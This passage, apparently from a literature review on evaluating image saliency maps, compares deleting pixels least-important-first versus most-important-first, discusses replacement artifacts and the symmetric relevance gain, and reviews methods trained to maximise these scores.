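Again with invented numbers, suppose that removing the bottom pixels of a poor but compact map causes a loss of 0.15 from missing evidence and 0.05 from artifacts. For an accurate but scattered map, the losses are 0.02 and 0.25. The test measures only the totals, 0.20 and 0.27, so it ranks the compact map higher, even though that map's bottom pixels held more than seven times as much evidence. The test ranks the worse map higher whenever the difference in artifact losses (here 0.20) favors that map and is larger than the difference in evidence losses (here 0.13).

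The bias can also exaggerate a correct result. Maps A and B differ by only 0.05 in the evidence their bottom pixels contain, but their least-first losses differ by 0.25.

The exaggeration can apparently be large in practice. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiments with black squares, least-first deletion beat random deletion by 0.40 in area under the accuracy curve. With layer masking, the lead for the same saliency maps was 0.13. Most of the original lead seems to have come from the extra damage done by scattered black squares, not from how well the maps identified unimportant patches. For irregular segments, the lead shrank less, from 0.37 to 0.26.

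*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) provides more direct evidence for the advantage of smooth maps. Grabska-Barwińska deleted pixels using each image's own saliency map, and also using maps that the same method had produced for other images. These borrowed maps have the method's usual texture but contain no information about the image being tested. She then measured how much of the image she could remove before the network changed its decision.

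Smoother maps, which combined several layers, allowed more of the image to be removed than single-layer maps did, even when the maps came from other images. This was true for both VGG-16 and ResNet50, in either order of deletion. Smoothness is therefore enough to improve a least-first score, even when the map contains no information about the image.

This is a problem for the random baseline in Srinivas and Fleuret's test. Randomly chosen pixels are scattered, so the baseline estimates the artifacts of a scattered map and overestimates those of a compact one. A compact map could therefore beat the baseline without being faithful. For instance, a map with a soft blob in the middle of every image would make the test delete the margins first, which matter little in many photographs.

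FullGrad itself probably benefits, because it adds up feature maps from all convolutional layers, and the maps from deeper layers are small and become smooth when enlarged. Grabska-Barwińska notes that deeper layers usually contain more feature maps, so FullGrad gives extra weight to low-resolution maps. This may explain part of its lead over input gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which all produce finer-grained maps.

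It does not explain why FullGrad also beat Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarser still. That part of the result is better evidence for FullGrad, but it could depend on how the software breaks ties. Grad-CAM usually sets negative values to zero, so many pixels can tie for the lowest score, and the order in which they are deleted could affect a test concentrated on the bottom few per cent.

A recent comparison shows a similar but much weaker pattern with a replacement designed to hide the shape of the deleted area. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its method had the best least-first score on all three networks tested, but the best most-first score on only one. On the other two, it finished 0.001 to 0.003 behind BIG, a method whose maps emphasise edges. Differences this small are weak evidence, and the paper attributes them to edge-heavy maps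 being good at picking out the most influential pixels, not to artifacts caused by those maps.

### The order of the top pixels

Least-first deletion also gives little information about which of the important pixels matter most. If a dog fills 20% of a photograph and the network ignores the background, every map that ranks the whole dog above the whole background can produce the same curve until 80% of the image is gone. This is true whether the map ranks the face or a patch of plain fur highest.

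An evenly filled silhouette of the dog would do equally well over that stretch. Such a map can be a poor explanation. A map that highlighted all of the handwritten 3 that Samek and colleagues discuss would show where the digit is, but not which parts distinguish it from an 8 or a 9.

If the test continues to the end, the order of the dog's pixels does affect the last fifth of the curve. By then at least 80% of the image consists of replacement pixels, so the network's output is least reliable in the part of the curve that would distinguish a good ranking from a mediocre one. Most-first deletion removes the same pixels while most of the image is still intact.

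In a March 2026 benchmark, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues found that insertion, the reverse of least-first deletion, has its own bias. They studied networks that assign a class to every pixel and measured the network's average confidence within a target region, such as all the pixels of a cat. For deletion, they replaced the top 20% of the region's pixels with a mean value. For insertion, they restored the same pixels to an image made entirely of that mean value.

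The method that did best on deletion had the lowest insertion gains on both datasets, 0.097 and 0.031. The highest were 0.281 and 0.123, from a version of Grad-CAM. Sakib and colleagues say that insertion tends to favour broader maps, and they use it only as a supplementary measure.

The comparison covered only four methods and did not vary the breadth of their maps separately, so it does not measure the effect of breadth. The gains also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.196 around the highest figure. The method that won on deletion makes its maps by masking squares of a grid and recording how far the confidence falls, which gives it an advantage in a deletion test.

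### What defenders can reply

Smoothness alone does not guarantee a good least-first score. If a compact map highlights the wrong region, the test deletes the object early, and this loss of evidence can easily hurt the score more than the reduction in artifacts helps it. When two maps have a similar texture, their artifact effects should be similar and largely cancel out. The bias is most serious when a test compares coarse maps with fine-grained ones, as Srinivas and Fleuret's did.

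The choice of test also depends on what the map is for. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that keeping only the selected features and deleting them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that researchers should justify their choice of test by what the explanation is supposed to tell people. If a doctor uses a map to decide which parts of a scan are safe to ignore, removing those parts is the natural check, and the exact order of the top pixels matters less.

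Srinivas and Fleuret, like Khakzar and colleagues, adopted least-first order but also used a separate test with retraining to check whether the top-ranked pixels were important.

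## The case for removing the most important pixels

People usually read a saliency map for its bright areas. If the map highlights a dog's ears, a viewer concludes that the ears affected the network's output. Most-first deletion tests that conclusion directly by removing the ears first. A least-first test might show that the grass behind the dog had no effect, but viewers rarely want to know that.

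Most-first deletion also tests how a map orders the top pixels. Suppose a dog fills 20 of an image's 100 patches. The five patches showing its face add 0.6 to the model's output, and the other 15 add 0.4 in equal shares. One map ranks the face first, and another ranks it last among the dog's patches. After five most-first deletions, the output is 0.40 with the first map and 0.87 with the second, with 95% of the image intact in both cases.

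The most informative part of a most-first curve therefore comes early, while the image still resembles the original. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, point out that the score depends mainly on the top of the ranking, even if the test deletes every pixel. If the map ranks the most important regions first, the model's output has already dropped by the time the test removes the rest.

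### Deleting less than 1% of the pixels

Ying, Li and Lian (2022), in *Understanding CNNs from excitations*, reply to Srinivas and Fleuret's proposal. They argue that a saliency map describes the network's behaviour only around one image, so a test should stay close to that image. They also believe that deleting a very small area avoids the problem of sharp edges. They deleted less than 1% of the pixels in most-first order and, for comparison, up to 10% in least-first order.

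They fine-tuned AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and VGG-16 to 100% accuracy on Dogs vs. Cats and ImageNet, then tested them on 1,000 images from each dataset (one per class for ImageNet). Their own saliency method separates each layer's inputs into those that push the layer's output in the direction it took and those that push against it. This produces a positive map and a negative map, which are added to make a combined map. They compared the positive map with Grad-CAM, two of its variants (Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM), FullGrad and guided backpropagation.

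Guided backpropagation did best overall when the most important pixels were removed first, and the positive map came second. The table shows how much the average class probability fell with guided backpropagation and with the combined map, which Ying and colleagues tested separately.

| Network and images | Guided backpropagation, 0.1% deleted | 0.5% | 1% | Combined map, 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
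| AlexNet, Dogs vs. Cats | 0.033 | 0.090 | 0.127 | 0.447 |
| VGG-16, Dogs vs. Cats | 0.016 | 0.062 | 0.101 | 0.074 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.040 | 0.286 | 0.496 | 0.756 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.317 | 0.541 | 0.421 |

When the least important pixels were removed first, guided backpropagation came last in all four settings, and parts of its curves fell below the bottom of the charts. The positive map did best when very few pixels had been removed, but Grad-CAM and FullGrad sometimes did better as more were removed.

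### Why guided backpropagation came first and last

Ying and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may identify the pixels the network is sensitive to rather than the salient ones. That is plausible, but their results fit at least three explanations.

Guided backpropagation might rank the top pixels well and the rest badly. Its scores might also be so scattered that deletion causes strong artifacts at both ends of the ranking, which would improve its most-first score and worsen its least-first score. A third possibility is that Ying and colleagues ranked its pixels by signed score, even though they define the unimportant pixels in their own maps as those with values near zero. The least-first test would then have started with strongly negative pixels, which can matter a great deal.

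Two other findings make it harder to accept the most-first result as proof of faithfulness. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, the three methods with isolated top pixels always beat those with smoother maps, and guided backpropagation was one of the three. When Gevaert and colleagues replaced all of a network's weights with random values, guided backpropagation's new maps were still noticeably correlated with the originals on all eight datasets, so its maps depend only partly on what the network has learned. The positive map's result is more convincing because the map did well in both removal orders.

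Deleted pixels can be scattered even when they cover a small area. In a 224 × 224 image, 1% is about 500 pixels. If these are isolated, they can create about 2,000 borders with the remaining pixels, compared with about 90 if they form a single square block. Ying and colleagues themselves speculate that isolated pixels may affect a network more than continuous regions do.

Another of their experiments shows how much this can depend on the network. On Dogs vs. Cats, they deleted the 1% of pixels that the combined map marked as the strongest evidence against the class, which should raise the class probability. With AlexNet, the probability rose by 0.010, while deleting the top 1% of the same map lowered it by 0.447, so the test clearly distinguished the two ends of the map. With VGG-16, the probability fell by 0.083, slightly more than the 0.074 it fell after they deleted the top 1%. Ying and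 colleagues suspect that the negative pixels lay mostly on the animal, so that deleting them also disturbed the pixels around them. Whatever the reason, a fall in VGG-16's output after a 1% deletion was not good evidence that the deleted pixels supported the class.

### Small changes can be adversarial

Ying and colleagues also used their maps to guide adversarial attacks. They computed a successful attack on each image, then kept only the changes to the 0.5% to 3% of pixels that the map scored highest. Attacks restricted to the positive map's top pixels succeeded several times as often as those restricted to the top pixels from Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++. Changing a very small but well-chosen area is therefore enough to mislead these networks.

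Someone could still choose the pixels to suit the test, even though this experiment does not show that deletion itself works like an attack. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues cite Wang and Wang (2024), who optimised pixel orders for the deletion score. The resulting orders changed the output as much as possible but no longer described how the network behaves. A very low most-first score may therefore mean that a method is good at finding damaging deletions.

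### When the output falls too quickly

On ImageNet, deleting the top 1% of pixels in the combined map lowered AlexNet's average class probability by 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1. A test that records the output only after every 10% of pixels would miss nearly all of this fall. The problem also occurs in newer networks. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), the class probability of a small vision transformer fell steeply over the first 20% of deleted pixels and was near chance by 40%.

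When the output collapses quickly, differences between maps look small in the area under the whole curve. Suppose the output falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 after 1% of the pixels are removed using one map, and after 2% using another. The areas under the whole curves are 0.005 and 0.010. If the test stops at 2%, the average outputs are 0.25 and 0.50.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, express the limit with a simple formula:

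most-first gain = area under the random curve − area under the most-first curve.

The area under a map's deletion curve cannot be negative, so the map's gain over random deletion cannot exceed the area under the random curve. If that area is 0.15, even a perfect map can gain at most 0.15. In experiments with 40 combinations of network, replacement and patch size, the gap between saliency methods grew with the area under the random curve (a correlation of 0.88). Besides adding artifacts, a harsh replacement therefore leaves less room for good maps to stand out.

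### Which output to measure

A map that explains the raw score for a class can also do badly in a most-first test that measures the probability of that class. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives the example of a photograph with a passenger car and a locomotive. Both add to the raw score for "passenger car", but the locomotive adds more to the score for its own class, so it lowers the probability of "passenger car".

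Cai and colleagues show that deleting a feature can lower a class's raw score but raise its probability. This can happen whenever the feature adds less to that class's raw score than to the scores of rival classes. Suppose two classes have raw scores of 3 and 2, and one feature contributes 1 to the first and 2 to the second. Deleting it leaves scores of 2 and 0. The first class's raw score falls by a third, but its probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88. A map that correctly describes the raw score would mark this feature as positive evidence and lose points in a test that measures probability.

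Ying and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch on AlexNet. They darkened up to 0.1% of the pixels by a single step on the 0–255 scale, which is too little to create a visible edge. When they picked the pixels with the combined map, the raw score fell in at least 99.8% of images. When they used the positive map, which had ranked second in the most-first test on probabilities, the score fell in only 42% to 50%.

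The simplest remedy is to measure the quantity the map is meant to explain. For a map meant to explain why the network chose one class over the others, one option is another most-first test, from Gevaert and colleagues, which counts how many top pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes.

### Does stopping early help?

Like Samek and colleagues, Gevaert and colleagues delete at most 15% of the pixels to limit the influence of unfamiliar images. Stopping early leaves out the least reliable part of the curve and, as the example above shows, makes differences at the top of the ranking easier to see.

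It does not solve the problem of scattered deletions and may worsen it, because it keeps the part of the curve where random deletion had its greatest advantage in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*.

### Does deleting patches help?

Deleting whole patches reduces scatter, because the test averages the scores within each patch. Gevaert and colleagues include a version that divides the image into about 100 segments of similar colour. They expect a method that finds a few highly disruptive pixels to do well when the test deletes single pixels, but not necessarily when it deletes segments. The two versions agreed less on large photographs than on small images such as handwritten digits, so the choice between pixels and segments matters most for the images on which researchers usually test saliency maps.

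Blücher and colleagues found that when randomly chosen patches were replaced with something simple, such as the mean colour, networks kept more of their original confidence if the patches were larger. Smaller patches worked better when they were filled in from the surrounding image, because a small gap is easier to fill convincingly.

Patches are not sufficient on their own. With Balasubramanian and Feizi's black squares, for example, random deletion was still more damaging than most-first deletion. Patches also weaken two of the arguments for most-first order. A test that deletes whole patches cannot check the ranking of pixels within a patch, and it is hard to keep its deletions small. With 100 segments, Ying and colleagues' 1% limit would allow the test to delete about one segment.

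### Does a milder replacement help?

A milder replacement creates weaker edges but may leave the evidence in place. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared filling each segment with its own mean colour and filling all segments with one fixed colour, such as black, white or pink. The mean colour changed the network's output less, and the gap widened with smaller segments, which are more uniform in colour. A most-first test with this replacement could make a good map look poor, because much of the information it is supposed to delete remains in the image.

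The replacement value also affects which pixels count as important, even without artifacts. In a linear model, replacing a pixel of value x with a value b lowers the output by w(x − b), where w is the pixel's weight. If one pixel has weight 2 and value 0.6, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9, replacing each with black (0) lowers the output by 1.2 and 0.9 respectively, so the first pixel matters more. With mid-grey (0.5), the drops are 0.2 and 0.4, so the second matters more.

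Studies differ on how much the choice of replacement for removed pixels matters. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 between most-first scores that used a constant, a blur and random values as replacements, and concluded that the three versions are largely redundant. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet images, and found that the methods' ranking depended heavily on the replacement.

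These results are compatible. Gevaert and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each saliency method and then averaged them, so the correlations show that the same images tend to score high or low whatever the replacement. The ranking of the methods could still change with the replacement, so the result from *Back to the Baseline* is more relevant for choosing between methods. Generated replacements that look realistic seem more promising, since Blücher and colleagues found that most-first rankings agreed best with them.

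### Current use

Deleting the most important pixels first remains common, and researchers have extended the test beyond image classifiers. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply it to models that answer questions about images. They delete the highest-ranked pieces of the image, or of the image and the question together, and measure how likely the model still is to give its original answer. They also report an insertion test, and justify both tests as following earlier work.

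*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of vision transformers with many of their weights removed, also combines deletion with insertion. It fills missing pixels with zeros in both tests, so its insertion test is the same as a least-first test. It reports how much better each map scores than a random map on the same image, which partly corrects for differences in how easily the networks lose confidence.

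Papers that use most-first deletion without insertion are harder to find. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) comes close, but it uses time series instead of images. It removes the highest-ranked stretches of each series and tries three replacements for them, with random and reversed rankings as controls. The reversed ranking is in effect a least-first test, but it is used only to check the main result.

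Most-first order is not universal either. *DAVE* (2026), which proposes a saliency method for vision transformers, deletes pixels only from least to most important and says this follows standard protocols. The order can change which method scores best. In *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), the proposed method, BiCAM, had the best least-first score on ImageNet, 0.548 against 0.530 for its closest rival, AGCAM. In most-first order, where lower is better, AGCAM did better, with 0.161 against BiCAM's 0.165.

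## The case for combining both orders

Deleting the most important pixels first favours scattered maps, while deleting the least important first favours smooth ones. If the two biases are about equally strong, subtracting one result from the other should remove most of both biases. Blücher and colleagues proposed a score of this kind after finding that neither order gave consistent results on its own.

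### Forty versions of the same test

Blücher and colleagues ran both tests on 100 random ImageNet photographs, using 40 different set-ups. These covered every combination of:

- five replacements: the mean colour of the dataset, a colour taken from the image itself, patches from a random training image, a simple algorithm that fills gaps from the surrounding pixels (inpainting), and a diffusion model that generates realistic content
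- four patch counts: 25, 100, 500 and 5,000 per image
- two ResNet50 networks with the same architecture but different training.

In each set-up they ranked LRP, input gradients, smoothed input gradients, integrated gradients, gradient × input (each pixel's gradient times its value) and random order.

Most-first deletion produced 17 different rankings across the 40 set-ups, and least-first deletion produced 23. With only 100 images, some of these rankings may differ by chance. Still, Blücher and colleagues warn that someone could in principle promote any method by choosing a set-up that favors it. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) raises the same concern about faithfulness scores in general, which have at least three settings that the tester can choose.

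The table shows how three of the methods ranked with two of the replacements.

| Replacement and order | Best | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-image patches, most-first | Integrated gradients | LRP | Input gradients |
| Training-image patches, least-first | LRP | Input gradients | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion, most-first | LRP | Input gradients | Integrated gradients |
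| Diffusion, least-first | Integrated gradients | LRP | Input gradients |

Changing only the removal order or only the replacement for removed pixels moves integrated gradients from one end of the ranking to the other, but changing both leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Measuring how well a network copes with deletion

To explain this pattern, Blücher and colleagues measured how much each set-up disrupts the network's predictions. They deleted patches in random order and recorded the probability of the class the network had originally predicted. Their reliability measure, here called R, is the area under this random baseline curve, averaged over many random orders. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that the network still gives its original class a high probability after many random deletions.

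They also tried using the network's highest probability for any class. This can rise again late in the test, when the network confidently classifies the image as a checkerboard or as whatever object the replacement patches show. R avoids this problem because it uses only the original class.

The choice of replacement affected R the most. Diffusion gave the highest values. Patches from training images gave low values, even though each patch is part of a real photograph, because the pasted content doesn't match the rest of the image. The number of patches and the choice of network had the next largest effects, and the shape of the patches had the smallest.

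Training has the most surprising effect. When mean-colour patches covered much of the image, the standard ResNet50 lost confidence quickly, but the other ResNet50, whose training had included many heavily altered images, still confidently predicted the right class. Blücher and colleagues conclude that it had learned to ignore flat patches. A deletion that looks crude to a person may therefore have little effect on a particular network.

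R reflects both artifacts and the evidence that random deletion removes. A replacement can also raise R by leaking information. When Blücher and colleagues used segments that followed the outlines of objects, R rose for the mean colour, the image's own colours and the training-image patches, probably because the outlines revealed the objects.

Even so, R predicted the rankings fairly well. Blücher and colleagues measured how close each set-up's ranking came to the most common one, which was the same in both orders. This closeness had a correlation with R of 0.79 in most-first order and 0.45 in least-first order. Its correlations with the number of patches were 0.57 and 0.53, respectively.

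### How much a good map can gain

R is the area under the random curve, so the most-first gain described earlier is R − most-first area, and it cannot exceed R. Its counterpart is

least-first gain = least-first area − R.

A higher gain is better in both orders. The least-first area cannot exceed 1, so the least-first gain cannot exceed 1 − R. If a crude replacement gives an R of 0.2, even a perfect map can gain at most 0.2 in most-first order and 0.8 in least-first order. If a realistic replacement gives an R of 0.7, the limits are 0.7 in most-first order and 0.3 in least-first order.

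Most-first deletion should therefore separate methods best when the replacement is realistic, and least-first deletion when it is crude. The average gap between the methods' curves fits this, since its correlation with R was 0.88 in most-first order, as already mentioned, and −0.92 in least-first order.

This also explains the table above. Good maps can score much better than poor ones under most-first deletion with diffusion and least-first deletion with training-image patches, and LRP ranks first in both tests. Under the other two combinations, good maps can score only slightly better, and integrated gradients ranks first in both.

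However, a large spread between methods does not show that the test measures faithfulness, because crude pixel replacement could also widen the spread by exaggerating the difference between scattered and compact maps. At the lowest values of R, random order beat established methods in both tests, which suggests that artifacts dominated the results.

Least-first deletion therefore involves a trade-off, because it has the most room for improvement when the deletions disturb the network most. Blücher and colleagues found a medium R the best compromise. Most-first deletion avoids this trade-off, but it needs realistic replacements for the deleted pixels, and generating them with a diffusion model takes far more computing time.

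### The symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues avoid choosing between the orders by adding the two gains. They call the sum the symmetric relevance gain, or SRG:

SRG = (least-first area − R) + (R − most-first area) = least-first area − most-first area.

R cancels out in the subtraction. A random map scores zero on average, and the upper limit is 1 whichever replacement is used. In the earlier four-patch example, the correct map scores 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and the map that swaps the top two patches scores 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16.

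The best possible score in that example is 0.20, so the limit of 1 means little in practice. A map can approach 1 only if one small patch determines almost the whole output. If the network uses evidence from all over the image, even a perfect map will score low, so SRG values are hard to compare across images or networks.

Across the 40 set-ups, the SRG gave only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. Its scores were also more stable. For LRP, the variance across set-ups was 0.0005 for the SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the most-first gain and 0.0128 for the least-first gain.

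These variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two gains. When a change of set-up raises one by 0.1, it lowers the other by almost as much. Part of this correlation arises because R is added in one gain and subtracted in the other. Comparing the SRG with the two areas themselves would be a fairer test of its stability.

The rankings probably agree better because the removal order with more room for improvement produces larger differences between methods, and these outweigh the differences in the other order. Suppose that, with a crude replacement, one method has a least-first gain of 0.40 and a most-first gain of 0.08, and another has 0.30 and 0.10. Their SRGs are 0.48 and 0.40, so the least-first result decides the ranking. The cancellation of R cannot explain the better agreement, because R is the same for every method within one set-up and subtracting it never changes their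 ranking.

In practice, the SRG behaves like a least-first test when the replacement for removed pixels is crude and like a most-first test when it is realistic. This is convenient if both orders test the same property, but otherwise the meaning of the score changes with the replacement.

The best support for the SRG comes from comparing it with a most-first test that uses diffusion. That test should be reliable but takes a lot of computation. Blücher and colleagues calculated the SRG with simple inpainting instead. Both tests used the standard ResNet50 and 25 patches.

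| Method | SRG, simple inpainting | Most-first gain, diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Smoothed input gradients | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Input gradients | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The cheap test ranks these five methods in the same order as the expensive one.

The replacement still matters for methods that delete patches to make their maps. Shapley values, for example, average the effect of a patch over many random combinations of the others. They had the highest SRG in this benchmark, 0.47, when the maps and the test both used simple inpainting. When the maps used the mean colour instead, the score fell to 0.40. That is still higher than any other method's, but the drop is larger than the gap between LRP and smoothed gradients.

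### Earlier difference scores

Samek and colleagues used the same measure, the area between the curves, in their appendix to compare replacements for the removed pixels. They expected a better replacement to give a larger area. Blücher and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this expectation, because the area for LRP hardly changed across their five replacements.

Later work mostly used the one-sided AOPC, which Shanklin and colleagues also formalise. Brocki and Chung revived the two-sided score in 2023, this time to compare maps, because it measures how well a map finds both the important evidence and the unimportant pixels. For maps with negative scores, it also partly measures how well the map separates evidence for the class from evidence against it.

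Many papers instead subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. This equals the SRG only if both tests use the same replacement. With the two different replacements in RISE, R no longer cancels. A random map then scores

R with blur − R with the constant,

which would be 0.3 if the two values were 0.5 and 0.2. This offset is the same for every method tested on a given network, so it does not affect their ranking. It does mean that a score of 0.3 might be no better than chance, and that scores for different networks are not directly comparable.

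### Agreement is not correctness

A test can give consistent results across set-ups and still be wrong. *Back to the Baseline* describes a possible example. It compared insertion scores under 11 replacements, using 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50, and found the rankings much more stable than those from most-first deletion. But 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out-of-distribution. The paper argues that, whatever the replacement, insertion favours maps that bring the image back in-distribution as quickly as possible.

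*Back to the Baseline* also tested the SRG with more saliency methods and replacements than Blücher and colleagues had used, and found it less consistent than they had reported.

One of its proofs suggests why no difference score can be fully independent of the replacement. For a linear model, it shows that gradient × input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion (covering parts of the image in turn) get the best possible deletion score when zeros replace the deleted pixels. When the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, input gradients and SmoothGrad are best. In each case, the same methods are also best for insertion, and therefore for the difference. This dependence on the replacement is not an artifact of misfiring edge detectors, since a linear model has none. It arises because the pixels that matter when blacked out are different from those that matter when noise is added.

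Artifacts cause a separate problem, because they cancel only if they are equally large in both orders. In Brocki and Chung's notation, with F for the most-first loss and U for the least-first loss,

SRG = F − U = (F_I − U_I) + (F_A − U_A).

Suppose the top and bottom of a map's ranking contain equally important evidence, but deleting pixels from the top causes more artifacts.

| Source of the loss | Most-first | Least-first | Difference |
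| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost evidence | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Artifacts | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The map has an SRG of 0.20, even though its ranking contains no information about which pixels matter. Conversely, a useful map would score zero if the losses from missing evidence were 0.30 and 0.10 and those from artifacts were 0.05 and 0.25.

The two orders may produce similar artifacts. Deleting the top 20% of a ranking creates the same borders as deleting the bottom 80%, so both orders create the same borders over a complete test. If the damage depended only on the number and position of the borders, the artifacts would cancel exactly.

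But the same border can reduce the network's confidence more in one order than in the other. Confidence can usually still fall a lot when 20% of the image is missing, but the output may already be close to zero when 80% is missing. Researchers have to measure whether the artifacts are equal for each network and replacement.

The argument about borders also fails if the test stops early. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), which applies the SRG to language models, deletes only the first 20% of the input in each order. An image test with the same limit would compare the borders around the top fifth of the pixels with those around the bottom fifth. If the top pixels are scattered over the object and the bottom pixels form a solid block of background, the artifacts could easily be as unequal as in the table.

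### What the combined score can hide

Some later papers have relied on the SRG's apparent independence from what replaces the removed pixels. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024), for example, calls the SRG more reliable than the one-sided scores and replaces pixels only with the mean colour.

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, used two replacements for the removed pixels and found that the choice between them still mattered. MambaLIFT is a saliency method for VMamba, a network that scans an image as a sequence of patches. They compared it with an existing method, MambaLRP, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their main score is the least-first area minus the most-first area, with removed pixels replaced by the mean colour. This score can exceed 1 because they used raw class scores instead of probabilities.

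| Network | Method | Most-first area | Least-first area | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VMamba-T (smaller) | MambaLIFT | 3.37 | 7.53 | 4.16 |
| VMamba-T (smaller) | MambaLRP | 3.50 | 7.37 | 3.88 |
| VMamba-B (larger) | MambaLIFT | 3.85 | 7.66 | 3.81 |
| VMamba-B (larger) | MambaLRP | 4.00 | 7.72 | 3.72 |

MambaLIFT has the better combined score on both networks. On the larger one, however, MambaLRP is slightly better in least-first order, which the combined score alone does not show.

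MambaLIFT's lead shrank when blur, rather than the mean colour, replaced the removed pixels. On the smaller network, the 95% confidence interval for the lead was 0.22 to 0.35 with the mean colour and 0.003 to 0.12 with blur. On the larger network, the interval with blur included zero, and Kakati and Puhan judged the two methods equivalent.

The detailed results in *Learn to Rank* are more favourable to the combined score. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the paper gives separate results for black, mean-colour and blurred replacements. The combined score ranks all nine methods, one of them in two versions, in the same order for all three. But deletion and insertion alone are almost as consistent. Each produces two different rankings across the three replacements, and these differ only in the order of two neighbouring methods. Combining the orders may therefore help less when the one-sided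 tests are already consistent.

### Training maps to get a high score

A high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness if someone designed the map to achieve it. Kakati and Puhan did this to a limited extent by choosing their method's settings on a separate set of 1,000 images. Changing one setting raised MambaLIFT's combined score from 2.79 to 4.10, and tuning MambaLRP in the same way raised its score from 1.89 to 3.85. Both improvements are several times larger than the 0.25 difference between the two methods after tuning.

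Testing on new images shows that the settings were not tuned to particular photographs, but they could still have been tuned to the test itself. Kakati and Puhan chose the settings using mean-colour replacement, which may be one reason MambaLIFT's lead shrank when blur was used instead.

*Learn to Rank* trains a network to produce maps with the best combined score by minimising the deletion area minus the insertion area. Ordinary sorting gives no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation of it.

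The paper warns that optimising individual pixels could exploit fine-grained artifacts and weaknesses specific to the network. To reduce this risk, its method ranks square regions 8 to 32 pixels wide, keeps changing the size and position of the grid, and penalises isolated peaks in the map.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, also train a network to make maps, but they optimise only the least-first part of the score. At each step, they keep a random number of the highest-ranked pixels, replace the rest and reward the map if the original class remains likely. Averaged over all possible numbers of kept pixels, this reward is the insertion area, which is the same as the least-first area. The training never removes only the top pixels and leaves the rest of the image intact.

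Ra-NEM was evaluated by subtracting its deletion score with black from its insertion score with blur. It did best on three of four networks but came fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532. Training for a score does not guarantee the highest score, because the map-making network has to predict a good map for each new image instead of optimising the map for that image.

Ra-NEM also did well when the most important pixels were removed, though it was not trained for this. On a ResNet50, blacking out its top 16.8% of pixels was enough on average to change the predicted class, compared with 24.2% for RISE. This suggests that Ra-NEM learned to find pixels that matter to the network, or at least pixels whose removal disturbs it.

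The combined score still depended on what replaced the removed pixels. On ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with black, 0.429 with noise and 0.261 with blur. It beat RISE and integrated gradients with all three, but its lead over RISE fell from 0.199 with black to 0.063 with blur.

One of Ra-NEM's maps shows how this kind of training could mislead. For a photograph of a hammer, it highlights the handle and the outline of the head, and Møller and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't need most of the head to recognise the hammer. However, keeping only an outline on a plain background produces a simple drawing of a hammer. The training rewards images that remain recognisable, so it might favour outlines even if the network relied on the metal surface in the original photograph.

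A combined score should be harder to exploit than a most-first score. If a map ranks pixels highly only because deleting them disturbs the network, those pixels will probably provide little evidence for the class when they are the last ones left, so the map would do badly in least-first order. Exploiting both tests would require pixels whose removal disturbs the network and whose presence is enough to trigger the right class.

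Results on other tests suggest that some of the improvement from training is specific to the combined score. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the method from *Learn to Rank* had a combined score of 0.716, and TIS, which makes maps by removing tokens from a transformer, had 0.565. On ROAD, a test by Rong and colleagues that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels, the difference between the two orders was 0.555 for the new method and 0.543 for TIS, a lead of 0.012 compared with 0.151 on the combined score.

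*Learn to Rank* also tested whether its maps work for a different network. A version trained on ViT-B/32 scored 0.650 when applied to ViT-B/16, higher than the 0.624 of MDA, a rival method that optimised its maps for ViT-B/16 itself. *Learn to Rank* suggests that networks that classify an image correctly tend to use similar evidence. This is plausible, but it also means that a map can score well without reflecting anything specific to the network being tested.

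*Learn to Rank* also ran an experiment in which the correct explanation was known. It added a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses and fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on the altered images. The fine-tuned network recognised every sunglasses image that had a circle. The map-making network, trained on the original ViT-B/16, did not highlight the circle at first. After a few steps of optimising the combined score on the fine-tuned network, the map shifted towards the circle.

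## The case for repairing the deletion instead of choosing an order

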